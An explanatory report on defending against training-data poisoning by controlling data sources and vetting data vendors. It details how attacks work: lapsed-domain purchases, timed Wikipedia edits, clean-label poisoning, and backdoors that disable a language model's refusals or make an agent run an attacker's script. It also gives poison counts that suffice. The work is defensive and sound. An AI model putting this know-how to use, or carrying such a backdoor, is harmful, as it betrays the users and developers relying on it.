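# Controlling where training data comes from as a defence against data poisoning

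## What data poisoning is and where training data comes from

Data poisoning is the deliberate insertion or alteration of training data so that the resulting model behaves as an attacker wants. A model learns its behaviour from examples, so someone who can change the right examples can change the behaviour without touching the program. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025), dates the first known attack to 2006, against a program that wrote signatures for recognising computer worms. Defenders can filter the data, inspect the finished model, or control the source. Controlling the source means training only on data that the organisation collected itself or bought from suppliers it trusts, and keeping records of where each item came from.

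Documented attacks outside the laboratory are few and fairly crude. NIST considers poisoning difficult in the real world because the attacker needs some control over training. It describes three cases, all involving systems that kept learning after release. Users corrupted Microsoft's chatbot Tay within a day of its release in 2016. At about the same time, spammers sent Google millions of emails to mislead Gmail's spam filter, and attackers fed misleading samples to VirusTotal, a service that classifies malicious files. Nobody has yet reported a hidden trigger at work in a widely deployed system, according to *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of a US intelligence research programme on such triggers. The programme tried its detectors on models from public repositories and found no coordinated attack, but this is weak reassurance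 because the detectors often failed when researchers moved them from one kind of model to another.

### What the attacker is after

Some attackers poison training data to make the model useless, which NIST calls availability poisoning. In 2008, Nelson and colleagues attacked spam filters with spam full of words that occur in legitimate mail. After training on these messages, the filter began to reject legitimate mail too. Such an attack is usually easy to detect because the model's accuracy falls on any ordinary test.

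Targeted poisoning makes a model wrong on a few inputs the attacker chooses, without affecting its general performance. In the VirusTotal attack, for example, the attackers submitted similar but not identical samples of one ransomware family so that the service would misclassify that family. A developer who monitors only overall accuracy is unlikely to notice such an attack.

A backdoor is behaviour planted in a model that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Gu and colleagues built the first one, BadNets, in 2017. They added a small patch to some of the training images and changed the labels of those images to a class they had chosen. The classifier did well on clean images but put any image with the patch into the chosen class. Reese and colleagues give the example of a stop sign that it misread. In a language model, the trigger may be a phrase that switches off the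 model's refusals. The attacker has to put the trigger in both the training data and the later input, so a backdoor requires more access than the other attacks, but tests that lack the trigger will not activate it.

Poisoned data can also look correct to a reviewer. In a clean-label attack, the attacker controls some training examples but leaves their correct labels unchanged. One technique, feature collision, works roughly as follows. The attacker chooses a picture that the model should later get wrong, say of a particular fish, and then alters the pixels of a dog picture. The changes are too slight for a person to see, but they move the network's internal representation of the dog next to that of the fish. The reviewer sees a dog labelled "dog" and approves it. In training, the network learns to associate that region of its representation with "dog", so it also classifies the fish picture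 as a dog.

Clean-label attacks typically need more poisoned examples than attacks with false labels, but NIST considers them the more realistic threat because many people can submit an item without controlling its label. In malware classification, for example, anyone may upload a file, and antivirus software labels it. An audit that finds every label correct is therefore poor evidence that the dataset has not been poisoned.

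### How a model takes in its data

Labelling means attaching the desired answer to an example, such as "dog" to a photograph or "spam" to an email. Many classifiers learn from labelled examples in a single stage, while a large language model is trained in several. The first and largest stage is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a huge body of general text, and the text itself supplies the answer. NIST cites an estimate that a model of 520 billion parameters would need 11 trillion tokens to use its computing budget most efficiently. No staff could read that much text, and developers commonly gather it from all over the internet.

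Post-training then shapes the model's behaviour with smaller, chosen datasets. In NIST's example pipeline, people first write ideal answers for the model to imitate. They also compare alternative answers. A second model learns to predict their preferences, and the language model is trained further to score well by those predictions. Labelling here includes both writing and judging answers.

An organisation can realistically buy or commission a post-training dataset item by item, but it cannot do the same for pretraining text. Reese and colleagues review experiments in which poison from pretraining persisted through post-training, so careful sourcing of post-training data does not make up for carelessness with pretraining data.

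### Who can write into each route

The risk of poisoning from any data source depends on who can add data to it. This is often a much larger group than the supplier named on the contract or the download page.

| Route | Who can write into it |
|---|---|
| Public web dataset | Its curators; present and future owners of the sites it links to; editors of any crowd-written pages in it |
| The organisation's own crawl | Anyone who can publish a web page or post on someone else's |
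| Licensed archive | The archive's authors and staff, outside contributors, intruders in its systems |
| Annotation firm | Individual annotators, their supervisors, anyone using an annotator's account |
| Sensors | Whoever controls the device, its connection or the scene in front of it |
| Users | Every user, including those who join in order to attack |
| Text generated by another model | Whoever trained that model, poisoned its data or supplies its prompts |

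The first row includes future owners because some large image datasets are lists of web addresses, and each user downloads the pictures afresh. One such dataset is LAION-400M, the example used in *Development-time threats* by OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security. When a site's owner lets the domain name lapse, whoever buys it can serve new pictures to everyone who trains on the list. *AI Data Security*, guidance that the US National Security Agency issued jointly with five other agencies (NSA, 2025), puts the price of enough domains for an effective attack at roughly $1,000 in many instances, and as low as $60 for the COYO-700M dataset.

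Wikipedia is open to a different attack, which depends on timing. It publishes a copy of itself twice a month, at known times. A malicious edit made just before a copy is taken stays in that copy even if a volunteer removes it from the live page minutes later. The NSA cites an analysis which found that attackers could poison as much as 6.5% of Wikipedia in this way.

An organisation that crawls the web itself has no curator to catch a bad edit and no reference copy to compare pages against. Legitimate web pages change constantly and by any amount, so a change is not evidence of tampering. The NSA advises organisations that lack the resources for proper checks to avoid crawled data until some trust infrastructure exists.

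Licensed archives and annotation firms are safer in one respect, since the buyer knows whom to hold responsible. But a licence grants the right to use a text without establishing who wrote it, and a newspaper's archive may include readers' comments and syndicated copy. Annotators have more direct influence because their judgements are the training signal. Reese and colleagues describe an attack in which someone corrupts this preference data to teach the model a secret phrase that unlocks harmful answers to any request.

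Attackers can poison sensor data even when the organisation owns the sensors. Operators of industrial plants often retrain their intrusion detectors on readings from normal operation to keep up with slow changes in the plant. NIST describes how an attacker can imitate the signals of a corrupted sensor during retraining, so that the detector learns to accept a later attack as normal. Cameras record whatever is in front of them, and researchers have planted backdoors in face-recognition systems using sunglasses and earrings as triggers.

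Text generated by another model reflects the data that model was trained on. In one experiment covered by Reese and colleagues' review, a backdoor passed from a small "teacher" model to a larger "student", with success rates approaching 100%. But the method aligned the two models' internal features, so the experiment does not show that generated text alone would transfer a backdoor. An organisation that starts from another developer's finished model also inherits the influence of that developer's training data. NSA asks buyers to track the data behind the model and each earlier model it was built from.

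Training data from every source ends up in the organisation's own storage, where staff and intruders can also add or change data. OWASP recommends keeping external data and data collected in operation in separate areas with restricted access. This separation limits the damage when the data in one area is poisoned.

### Three questions that people run together

Buyers and auditors use "trusted data" as a single label for at least three properties: the source is honest, the data has not changed since it left the source, and the content is harmless. A poisoned copy of Wikipedia comes from an honest publisher and matches the published file exactly, but its content is harmful. When an attacker takes over a lapsed domain that hosted a dataset's pictures, the curator is honest and the original pictures were harmless, but the data has changed.

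Provenance is where a piece of data came from and what has happened to it since. A provenance record is a stored account of this that somebody else can check. Integrity is the property that data has not changed since a given moment, so data that was already bad at that moment can still have integrity. Some official documents use "integrity" differently. NSA, in a footnote, defines data integrity as the degree to which data deserves trust because of its provenance and lineage, and keeps the narrower meaning for data in transit. In NIST's taxonomy, an "integrity violation" is an attack that makes a model give wrong answers. Anyone who reads "integrity verified" in a supplier's paperwork therefore needs to know what moment the check goes back to and what the data was compared with.

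Choosing a vendor is one way to address the first question. The buyer relies on the vendor's people, systems and sources, and can ask for promises about all of them. NSA suggests requiring formal certification that a supplier's systems are free from known compromised data, though this would not cover compromised data that has yet to be discovered. Vendors also often source components, including training data, from elsewhere, as the Australian Signals Directorate (2025) points out in guidance on AI supply chains.

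Self-collection means that an organisation gathers or labels data with its own staff and systems, so it relies on its own honesty rather than a supplier's. The data also passes through fewer steps, which leaves fewer opportunities for someone to change it. Self-collection offers less assurance about who wrote the data than its reputation suggests, because an organisation that crawls the web itself still collects material written entirely by strangers.

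Provenance records help mainly with the second question. Combined with hashes and signatures, which let a reader detect alterations and identify who approved a file, they can show that the data in the training run is the data that left the source. They help with the first question by naming the source, but a name does not show that the source is trustworthy. They cannot answer the third question. The NSA makes this point about content credentials, which are signed provenance labels for media. These labels give context about an item's origin and edits, but nobody can tell from them alone whether the content is true.

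### The agencies' rule and NIST's mitigations

Three US agencies (the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency) and the national cyber security centres of the United Kingdom, Australia and New Zealand issued the May 2025 guidance. Their general rule is "To the extent possible, only use data from authoritative sources." They also advise organisations to track provenance, log the path that data takes through the AI system, and keep the history in a signed database that allows additions but not undetected edits. The guidance is not binding and is chiefly for organisations that run AI in their daily work, such as defence contractors and operators of critical infrastructure.

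The rule applies only "to the extent possible". A hospital that trains a classifier on its own scans can follow it closely, but the developer of a large language model, who needs trillions of tokens, can follow it in post-training and only partly before that. The rule also includes no test for whether a source is authoritative. For crawled data, NSA itself calls selecting trusted domains ad hoc and insufficient. It prefers agreement between sources, such as accepting an image and its caption only when the pair appears on many different websites.

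NIST does not treat source control as sufficient either. Its taxonomy covers other mitigations, each with known gaps. Data sanitisation removes suspect items before training. One early method drops any example that lowers the model's accuracy when added, but this misses backdoors that leave accuracy intact. Another approach trains several models on separate parts of the data and combines their predictions by vote, so poison in one part affects only one vote. Other methods reconstruct a backdoor's trigger from the trained model, but researchers developed most backdoor defences for image classifiers with fixed trigger patterns. NIST calls targeted poisoning "notoriously challenging to defend against" and suggests access controls, sanitisation, and attestation of provenance and integrity to reduce some of the risk.

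For web-scale data, NIST recommends that publishers release hashes and that downloaders check them. It also mentions filtering but warns that finding poison in a large corpus may be very difficult. One reason, shown by Khaddaj and colleagues, is that a backdoor cannot be distinguished from a naturally occurring feature of the data without some assumption about the attack.

The tools for answering the third question, whether the content is harmless, are thus the least reliable, which is the best argument for putting effort into the other two. This also makes the order of work important, because signing a dataset does not remove any poison already in it. In its advice on availability attacks, NIST has developers sanitise a dataset first and then protect it with provenance and integrity mechanisms.

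## How few poisoned examples are enough

How carefully an organisation should control its data sources depends partly on how many poisoned examples an attacker needs. Experiments since 2025 suggest that a few hundred documents can be enough for a simple backdoor, however much clean text is in the training data. Researchers used to state the amount needed as a percentage of the training data, which is reassuring for developers of large models because their training sets are enormous. At 0.1%, a rate common in earlier experiments, poisoning a model trained on 260 billion tokens would take 260 million tokens, or roughly 155,000 documents of 1,680 tokens each.

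### Pretraining: 250 documents at every size tested

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 language models from scratch to test whether the number of poisoned documents matters or their share of the training data. The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Each size was trained on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a standard rule for using a computing budget well, so the largest model received more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. The researchers also trained versions of the two smaller sizes on half and on twice the standard amount of text. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set at random positions and ran every combination three times.

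The backdoor made a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens. The researchers compared the perplexity of each model's output, a measure of how unpredictable text is, on 300 prompts with and without the trigger. A rise of more than 50 meant the text was noticeably degraded. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, but 100 documents were not enough. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the training data for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter model.

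A second experiment tested a different behaviour, switching from English to German after the trigger. Souly and colleagues continued training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, from halfway through its original run, with poison making up between 0.1% and 5% of the data. Success again depended on the number of poisoned examples the model had seen. However, the attack needed more examples when many of them were in the same batch, the group of examples a model processes before each adjustment. Poison scattered across a web crawl would rarely be concentrated in this way.

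Researchers have not settled why extra clean text makes so little difference. Larger models learn from fewer examples, which may offset the dilution. It probably also matters that clean text does not contain the trigger, so nothing in it contradicts the planted rule.

The researchers trained models to produce gibberish or unexpected German, which few attackers would go to much trouble for, and left open whether more complex behaviour requires more poison. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) also cautions that the result does not prove that 250 documents could teach a leading model to steal data. The largest model in the experiment was far smaller than the leading commercial ones.

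In a harder test, Hu, Hu and colleagues (*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, October 2026) pretrained models of up to 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, then turned them into agents that run commands on a user's computer. The backdoor was meant to make an agent issue a command that downloads and runs a script from the attacker's server. With 2,500 poisoned documents, 0.0005% of the data, the 4-billion-parameter agent issued the command on 1.4% of the prompts that contained the trigger. This is a generous count, since one success in 32 attempts at a prompt was enough. With 200 times as much poison, 0.1% of the data, the figure was 20%.

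The 2,500 documents were short and came to about 500,000 tokens, close to the 420,000 that were enough for gibberish. So a similar amount of poison had a much weaker effect when the behaviour was harder and the model went through full post-training afterwards. The comparison is rough, because the low-dose results come from single runs and are noisy (a dose 20 times larger than the smallest gave only 0.8%). A reasonable working threat level for a crude backdoor in pretraining is 250 documents, though a backdoor useful to an attacker probably takes more, perhaps far more.

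Less reassuringly, Hu and colleagues also found that larger models were more vulnerable to the same dose when the trigger was an ordinary-looking file path containing a company's name. With 0.1% poison, the success rate was 13.1% in the model with 0.6 billion parameters, 51.9% at 1.7 billion and 92.7% at 4 billion. The poisoned models also did as well as clean ones on standard tests (58.5% against 58.3% for the largest after pretraining).

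### Fine-tuning: from about 50 examples to about 1,000

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller dataset, as developers do in post-training. The number of poisoned examples needed at this stage matters directly to anyone choosing a supplier.

Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, so that it would answer harmful requests when a trigger followed them and refuse otherwise. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly changed the number of poisoned examples the attack needed. They summarised the results in a formula, where *n* is the size of the dataset and *k* the number of poisoned examples:

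success rate = 0.86 × n^(−0.86^k)

For a fixed success rate, 0.86^k × log *n* has to stay constant. Going from 1,000 to 100,000 examples multiplies log *n* by 5/3, and *k* has to rise by only three or four to compensate. The researchers warn that other formulas would fit the same data, so this one is better for illustrating how little dataset size matters than for predicting an attack.

The results were similar for GPT-3.5 Turbo, fine-tuned through OpenAI's public service. The attack that made the model switch to German needed between 50 and 90 poisoned examples to pass 80% success, whether the dataset held 1,000 examples or 100,000. Training settings mattered more than dataset size. The learning rate controls how far each example moves the model, and lowering it to a sixteenth of its highest value raised the number of poisoned examples required from 20 to 90.

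Other behaviours have needed more poisoned examples. *SilentCall* (2026) covers 161 fine-tuning runs on a 4-billion-parameter model, in which the planted behaviour was a hidden call to a software tool. A run counted as successful only if the backdoor worked at least 90% of the time. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples succeeded, even where they made up nearly half of the data. Success became common from about 1,000, and near the boundary between failure and success the result depended on the random seed. Clean examples had a different role here, since they taught the model to behave normally when the trigger was absent. With too few of them relative to the poisoned examples, the model would have misbehaved without the trigger and so exposed the backdoor. The amount of clean data varied only fourfold in these runs, compared with a hundredfold in the Llama experiment, so they are a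 weaker test of whether the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the data.

*The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) adds a case in which the attacker wants the model to leak proprietary training data. A fixed set of 100 poisoned examples worked about as well in a dataset of 10,000 as in one of 2,500, and in many configurations 50 did nearly as well as 200.

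The number of poisoned examples needed therefore varies about twentyfold with the behaviour, the model and the settings. One annotator on a long contract could produce even the largest number. If a supplier assures a buyer that "less than 1%" of a 100,000-item dataset is suspect, the dataset could still contain up to 1,000 suspect items, enough for every fine-tuning attack described here.

### Whether later training removes the backdoor

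Clean data weakens a backdoor more when it comes after the poison than when it is mixed in. Souly and colleagues continued to train their German-switching Pythia models on clean text for at least 1,700 steps. The backdoor faded slowly, at a rate that depended on how the poison had entered the training data. In the Llama experiments, training on 100,000 clean examples after the poisoned ones brought the attack's success rate almost to zero.

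Corrective examples worked faster still. When the researchers trained their poisoned GPT-3.5 Turbo models on German questions with English answers, 100 examples were enough to cut the success rate to below 30%. In Pythia, 2,000 such examples reduced it nearly to zero. But these examples directly opposed the planted behaviour, so a developer who does not know what an attacker has planted may have nothing suitable to train on.

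The October 2026 experiment with agents suggests that ordinary post-training does not reliably remove a backdoor. Hu and colleagues put each model through three clean stages: imitation of good answers, training on safety preferences, and practice on command-line tasks with automatic scoring. In the 4-billion-parameter model with the file-path trigger, the attack's success rate was 92.0% after the first stage and 92.7% after the last. It had been low before the first stage because the model had not yet learned the conversation format used for requests, so a test of the pretrained model alone could have missed the backdoor.

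The form of the poison may partly explain the difference. The documents that worked best stated the planted rule in ordinary prose, as if it were a fact about how a system behaves. Documents that imitated a conversation did much worse, at 3.2% against 92.7%. Hu and colleagues suggest that clean conversations can overwrite a learned pattern of response without correcting a learned "fact". A filter that looks for suspicious chat transcripts in web text would therefore miss the stronger attack.

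A developer also cannot count on repairing the model once the backdoor is discovered. Reese and colleagues consider how to remove a backdoor completely without harming normal performance an unsolved problem, since even a successful repair may leave some of the vulnerability behind.

### Whether an attacker can plant that many documents

Before 2023, most research on poisoning assumed that the attacker could get data into the training set. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) examined this assumption in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* and found two cheap ways for an attacker to insert data.

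One way to poison an image dataset is to buy lapsed domains that it still links to. At 2023 prices, $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, about 40,000 images, or the same share of COYO-700M. To see how many images an attacker would need, researchers replaced 1,000 in their own copy of LAION-400M, 0.00025% of the total, left the captions unchanged, and trained a model on the result. The attack made the model misclassify a chosen picture in 60% of cases. When the aim was instead to make a safety filter mark a harmless picture as unsafe, the attack succeeded more than 90% of the time.

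The researchers also bought several lapsed domains for each of the ten datasets they studied and recorded who requested the missing images, without serving any. Over six months they counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. Even on the day COYO-700M was released, $1,000 would have bought the domains that hosted 0.1% of its images. The researchers searched two datasets for signs that anyone had used the method maliciously and found none.

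The other way is to edit Wikipedia shortly before it makes one of its regular copies. Without making any edits themselves, Carlini and colleagues used past records to estimate how precisely an attacker could time a change and how quickly volunteers would reverse it. They concluded that 6.5% of malicious edits across the English edition could end up in a copy, which is the source of the widely quoted "6.5% of Wikipedia". They did not account for limits on the rate of editing or bans on abusive accounts, and they do not expect anyone to reach such a figure in practice. Most of the other language editions they examined were more exposed, with a median of 8.2% and a maximum of 25.3%.

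An attacker would need far less than the full 6.5%. Souly and colleagues estimate that the full 6.5% is equivalent to about 0.27% of Dolma, a commonly used pretraining dataset. That share is well over a thousand times larger than the share of their largest model's training data made up by 250 documents.

For the wider web, Hu and colleagues cite July 2026 work by Graf and colleagues, which found that planted text can get through realistic web-crawl pipelines. If attackers could plant text through ordinary posts on other people's sites, they would not need lapsed domains or Wikipedia edits.

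The weakness in linked datasets now has a partial fix. Six of the datasets publish hashes of their images, and the most popular download tool has an option to check them, but the check protects only people who turn it on. Three similar datasets that appeared after the paper was first released had no hashes of this kind. COYO-700M has a looser fingerprint, meant to tolerate harmless changes to an image, but an attacker can fool it.

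Researchers at Wikimedia, the foundation that runs Wikipedia, acknowledged the site's weakness before the paper came out. Carlini and colleagues proposed copying pages in random order, or holding each copy back so that moderators could correct it. They estimated that a delay of one day instead of five minutes would raise the proportion of bad edits caught from 50% to 90%. In May 2025 the NSA still recommended that Wikipedia and similar sites adopt these measures, and it described both attacks as viable threats. It is safer to assume that the weakness remains unless the supplier of a copy can show that someone reviewed the copy.

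### Why adding clean data helps little

In the same guidance, NSA advises developers to add more clean data to "outnumber" the poisoned examples until the model "forgets" them. The only condition is that there are few poisoned examples. The experiments on 72 models, which came out five months later, are strong evidence against this advice for backdoors. If a dataset contains 250 poisoned documents, doubling the clean data halves their percentage but leaves all 250 in place. In the experiments, the attack still worked with more than 20 times as much clean data.

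In fairness, the advice appears in a passage about inaccurate information, where it has more to recommend it. Correct statements can contradict false ones in a way that clean text cannot contradict a secret trigger. There is also evidence that the share matters when poison damages a model's general quality. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained pairs of models that differed only in whether part of the text was corrupted. They found that the relative increase in perplexity on clean text, Δ, approximately followed

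Δ ≈ C × ε^a

where ε is the poisoned share and C and *a* are constants fitted to the results. Lowering the share therefore reduces the damage. In the simplest theoretical models *a* equals 2, so that halving the share would cut the damage to a quarter, but the measured exponent was not a whole number and changed with model size and training time. A developer cannot use the formula to work out how much clean data to buy. The experiments also used larger poisoned shares than attackers aiming for a backdoor would need.

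### What using less open data achieves

Taking less data from an open source reduces the number of poisoned documents in the training set, while adding clean data from elsewhere does not. Suppose an attack requires 250 poisoned documents and the attacker has planted that many on the web. A developer who trains on a random tenth of the web data will pick up about 25 of them, too few for the attack to work. To get 250 into the training set, the attacker must plant about 2,500. In general, the attacker must plant the required number divided by the fraction of the data the developer keeps.

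| What the developer does | Poisoned documents in training, if the attacker plants 250 | Documents the attacker must plant to get 250 through |
|---|---|---|
| Uses all the web data | 250 | 250 |
| Uses all of it and doubles the clean data | 250 | 250 |
| Uses a random half | about 125 | about 500 |
| Uses a random tenth | about 25 | about 2,500 |
| Excludes the source | 0 | no number is enough |

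These figures are averages. An attacker who plants 2,500 documents has about an even chance of getting at least 250 into a random tenth. Planting about 2,750 would raise that chance to 95%, so the developer cannot rely on chance to stop an attacker who plants slightly more documents.

Cutting the share of open data thus raises the attacker's cost in proportion, which helps little if that cost was trivial. The $60 purchase described above gave control of about 40,000 images in LAION-400M. A developer who used a random tenth of that dataset would still get about 4,000 of them, four times as many as the researchers needed for their attack. Sampling is more effective against an attacker who must place every document by hand on actively moderated sites.

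The calculation also assumes that the developer samples at random. Developers tend to keep the sites they consider best, so the result depends on where the poisoned examples are. Keeping only well-maintained sites might remove every lapsed domain, but it would probably keep Wikipedia, including any malicious edits in the developer's copy.

Excluding a source prevents poisoning through it, however many examples an attacker can poison, as long as the same material doesn't enter through another source. A developer who drops Wikipedia from the list of sources but licenses a collection that contains it will still train on Wikipedia. Wikipedia makes up about 1.5% of the Pile, a public pretraining dataset, and developers have built smaller image datasets almost entirely from LAION's links.

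## Vetting a data vendor, and how vendors fail

Organisations that want to avoid the open web often buy their data. This limits the people who could poison it to the vendor's staff, contractors and suppliers, and anyone who can break into the vendor's systems. How much safer this is depends on how well the vendor knows those people and how much it will tell the buyer about them.

### What the buyer relies on with each kind of vendor

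An archive licensor owns existing material, such as a newspaper's back issues or a library of photographs, and sells the right to train on it. The buyer relies on the editors who approved the material at the time and on whoever has looked after the files since. Old material has an advantage because nobody writing in 1995 was trying to influence a language model. The buyer can also check a sample against copies in public libraries. The risk is greatest in recent material, in sections open to outside contributors, and in the export the licensor prepares for delivery.

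Annotation and expert-labour firms produce new data to order. One of them, Micro1, recruits and manages thousands of coders, lawyers, doctors and other professionals who review and correct model output, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI’s latest 20-something billionaire got his start at L.A. garage sales* (2026). Its competitors include Scale AI, Surge and Mercor. The buyer relies on the individual workers and on the firm's ability to identify them and check what they submit. Because the data is new, the buyer has no older copy to compare it with.

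A data broker buys datasets and resells them, while a marketplace lets sellers list their own. In both cases the buyer relies on somebody it has never dealt with. A broker may know only what the seller chose to tell it about the data's origin, and on a marketplace the seller can be the attacker. Unless the intermediary can name the original source and show how it checked that source, the buyer should treat the data much like an anonymous download.

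One company can fill several of these roles. In August 2026 Mercor, which mainly sells expert labour, was looking for failed or acquired startups whose internal data it could buy, according to 财闻's *AI训练转向聊天记录、电子邮件等真实工作数据，报价高达数十万美元* (2026). It wanted code, Slack messages, Google Drive files, emails and recordings of online meetings. Such a dataset includes text from anyone who emailed the startup, and none from experts engaged by Mercor. A buyer should therefore classify each dataset by how it was created, whatever the vendor's main business.

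### Why buying can be the safer choice

Buying data looks best in comparison with the open web. An attacker can get 250 documents into a web crawl just by publishing them where the crawler will find them. The attacker would have to get hired by a vendor, recruit someone who works there, or break in to get them into the vendor's dataset. Each route takes more effort than a web post and is likely to leave records, such as an identity document, a bank account or a login. If the buyer later finds poison, the vendor can look up who submitted it and withdraw everything else from that person.

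The contract also gives the vendor reasons to be careful, because the vendor has obligations to the buyer and, if it has few customers, a lot to lose by disappointing one. About 91% of Mercor's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from companies that develop large general-purpose models, according to *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026). A large vendor can also afford fraud specialists and may notice, for example, that two applicants share a bank account. An organisation hiring ten annotators of its own might never encounter that pattern.

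Many people still write the data, though. Mercor has recruited 50,000 experts, according to Forbes' *Mercor’s 23-Year-Old Billionaire Founders Grapple With Employee Fraud And North Korean Infiltration* (2026). Liability also has limits, because a backdoor might be discovered years after delivery, and the buyer would then have to prove whose data contained it. Compensation doesn't repair the model either, and the law firm Penningtons notes in *Legal perspectives on AI data poisoning* that repair often means retraining. For post-training, which uses relatively small datasets, a well-vetted vendor is probably a better source than an open crawl, but most of the advantage comes from the vetting.

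### Mapping the sources and checking the workers

Vetting starts with identifying everyone who contributes to the data. The buyer asks the vendor to name its subcontractors and the original source of each part of the dataset, then asks the subcontractors the same questions. Penningtons recommends examining how a vendor governs its subcontractors before signing anything, and lists web-scraped data bought from vendors among the ways poison can enter. Without these checks, an organisation that has stopped crawling the web may still buy web-scraped data without knowing it.

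Vendors usually fail at this step by giving a category, such as "licensed partners" or "public sources", instead of a name. Another warning sign is a labour firm that assumes its workers wrote everything they submitted. Contractors have sued Mercor over its handling of their data. Kommersant's *ИИ-компанию Mercor обвинили в раскрытии персональных данных работников партнерам*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that the suits also claim clients' models were trained on material that may belong to other companies. Mercor calls the allegations speculative and intends to contest them in court. If a worker pastes in a former employer's document, the true source is a company that is not on the map.

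The map also goes out of date. In July 2026 Mercor bought Deeptune, a startup that builds simulated software environments in which models practise tasks. The people who write such an environment also write the code that scores the model's attempts, so they can influence training without labelling any data. A buyer should ask for a new map whenever the vendor buys a company or adds a product.

Once the buyer has the map, it can ask how the vendor verifies each worker's identity. In April 2026 a federal judge in Massachusetts sentenced a New Jersey man to nine years in prison for his part in a scheme that placed North Korean IT workers at more than 100 American companies (Gerut, 2026, *North Korean IT workers are stealing remote jobs and raking in billions*). Data vendors are natural targets for the same fraud because they hire many workers remotely.

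Mercor appears to have been one such target. Five former employees described suspicions going back to November 2024 that North Korean operatives were working for the company under stolen identities, according to a fuller version of the same article, Forbes' *S 22 godine osnovali startup i postali milijarderi*. Some allegedly worked on projects for American laboratories such as Anthropic. One of the first suspects was a trusted project manager, whom Mercor dismissed after its fraud-detection systems confirmed the suspicion. A former employee recalled expecting to see a home in a candidate's video interview and instead seeing an office full of people in identical headsets. Another candidate's video showed the same room from a different angle.

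Mercor then tried several identity-checking systems and set up an anti-fraud team. It now works with Persona, an identity-verification company, and claims to have the best detection in its industry. The reports of suspected operatives come from former employees and do not show that anyone tampered with data. The wider scheme apparently aims to earn money for the North Korean state. Still, people with false identities may have reached projects for leading laboratories. Good work is no evidence of honesty, since colleagues considered the suspected operatives among the best at programming tasks, and one source said they worked up to 80 hours a week.

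Someone with a stolen identity may pass a single identity check at hiring, or an applicant may pass it under their own name and then hand the account to somebody else. Repeated checks at login make both harder, but they require the vendor to collect sensitive information about its workers. The lawsuits against Mercor concern this kind of material, including interview recordings, biometric data and monitoring of workers' computers. Closer checking gives the buyer more assurance but makes the vendor a more attractive target for thieves, so the buyer should ask how long the vendor keeps such data and who can see it.

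Access controls limit what a dishonest worker can reach. Annotators should see only the items assigned to them and should not be able to edit an item after submitting it. The vendor should assign items at random, so that nobody can choose the ones that suit an attack. Keeping workers from knowing which laboratory they are working for also makes it harder to target a particular laboratory. Futurism presents this secrecy at Mercor as a grievance of the workers, which it may well be.

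Managers need stricter controls than annotators because they can hire, approve and pay. Former Mercor employees told Forbes that the lead manager on the company's Anthropic account had signed up his father and brother as experts and paid them hundreds of thousands of dollars in bonuses. One or more colleagues reported him in late December 2025, after a mismatch emerged between what contractors had received and what Anthropic had been charged. Two of the sources said Anthropic did not know about the incident. Mercor recovered the money and said customers lost nothing.

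The case was about money, but a manager who can hire relatives as experts could hire an attacker's associates in the same way. An invoice check exposed him, but it would not have caught someone who billed correctly while planting bad data. Different people should therefore hire the experts, approve their work and pay them. Long hours and tight deadlines also make careful review harder. Former employees told Gazetteer SF, in *New troubles at Mercor*, that some teams worked until 2 a.m. to meet unrealistic deadlines.

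### Contract terms and certification

Penningtons recommends contract terms on data handling, audit, incident notice, data integrity and liability. Five terms matter most against poisoning, and each can fail even when the vendor has agreed to it.

| Term | What the vendor should have to do | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Source disclosure | Name the original source, the subcontractors and the worker account behind each item | The vendor discloses only the sources of the dataset as a whole, or stops at its direct suppliers |
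| Signed delivery | Hash each item when a worker submits it, and sign the list of hashes that goes to the buyer | The vendor hashes the files only on export, so the signature also covers anything altered before then |
| Breach notice | Report any suspected unauthorised access or internal fraud on the buyer's projects within a fixed number of hours | The duty covers only leaks of personal data, or begins only when an investigation ends |
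| Audit rights | Open worker records, access logs and review results to the buyer, including those of subcontractors | The buyer may read policies but not logs, or never uses the right |
| Indemnity | Pay the buyer's losses from poisoned data, including the cost of retraining | A cap limits payment to the fees for the dataset, or the vendor cannot afford to pay |

NSA recommends that creators digitally sign the original data, that anyone who revises it sign the revision, and that the buyer sign the dataset again on receipt. In a dispute, the signatures narrow down where a change took place. A signature tied to the person who made the change is more useful than one from the vendor as a company, which does not distinguish the annotator from the manager who edited the item afterwards.

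The fraud on the Anthropic account is a good argument for a broad notice clause. The buyer had an interest in knowing that the person running its project had placed relatives on the payroll. But a clause written for ordinary data breaches would not have obliged Mercor to tell anyone, because no outsider had broken in and no personal data had leaked.

An indemnity is worth only as much as the vendor can pay. Mercor passes about two-thirds of its revenue on to contractors, and its gross margin in 2025 was about 27%, according to 茄子. A young company with margins like these may be unable to pay for retraining a large model, even if it has promised to. Requiring insurance is a better safeguard than negotiating a higher cap on the indemnity.

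Besides the provider's certificate described earlier, NSA wants curators to certify, to the best of their ability, that a dataset contained no malicious or inaccurate material when it was published. Ideally, NSA would also like them to describe their filtering methods and supply proof, such as test results, that the methods work. Even an honest certificate is close to worthless without a description of the search, because a vendor that has never looked for poison can truthfully say it knows of none.

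### The trial batch and its limits

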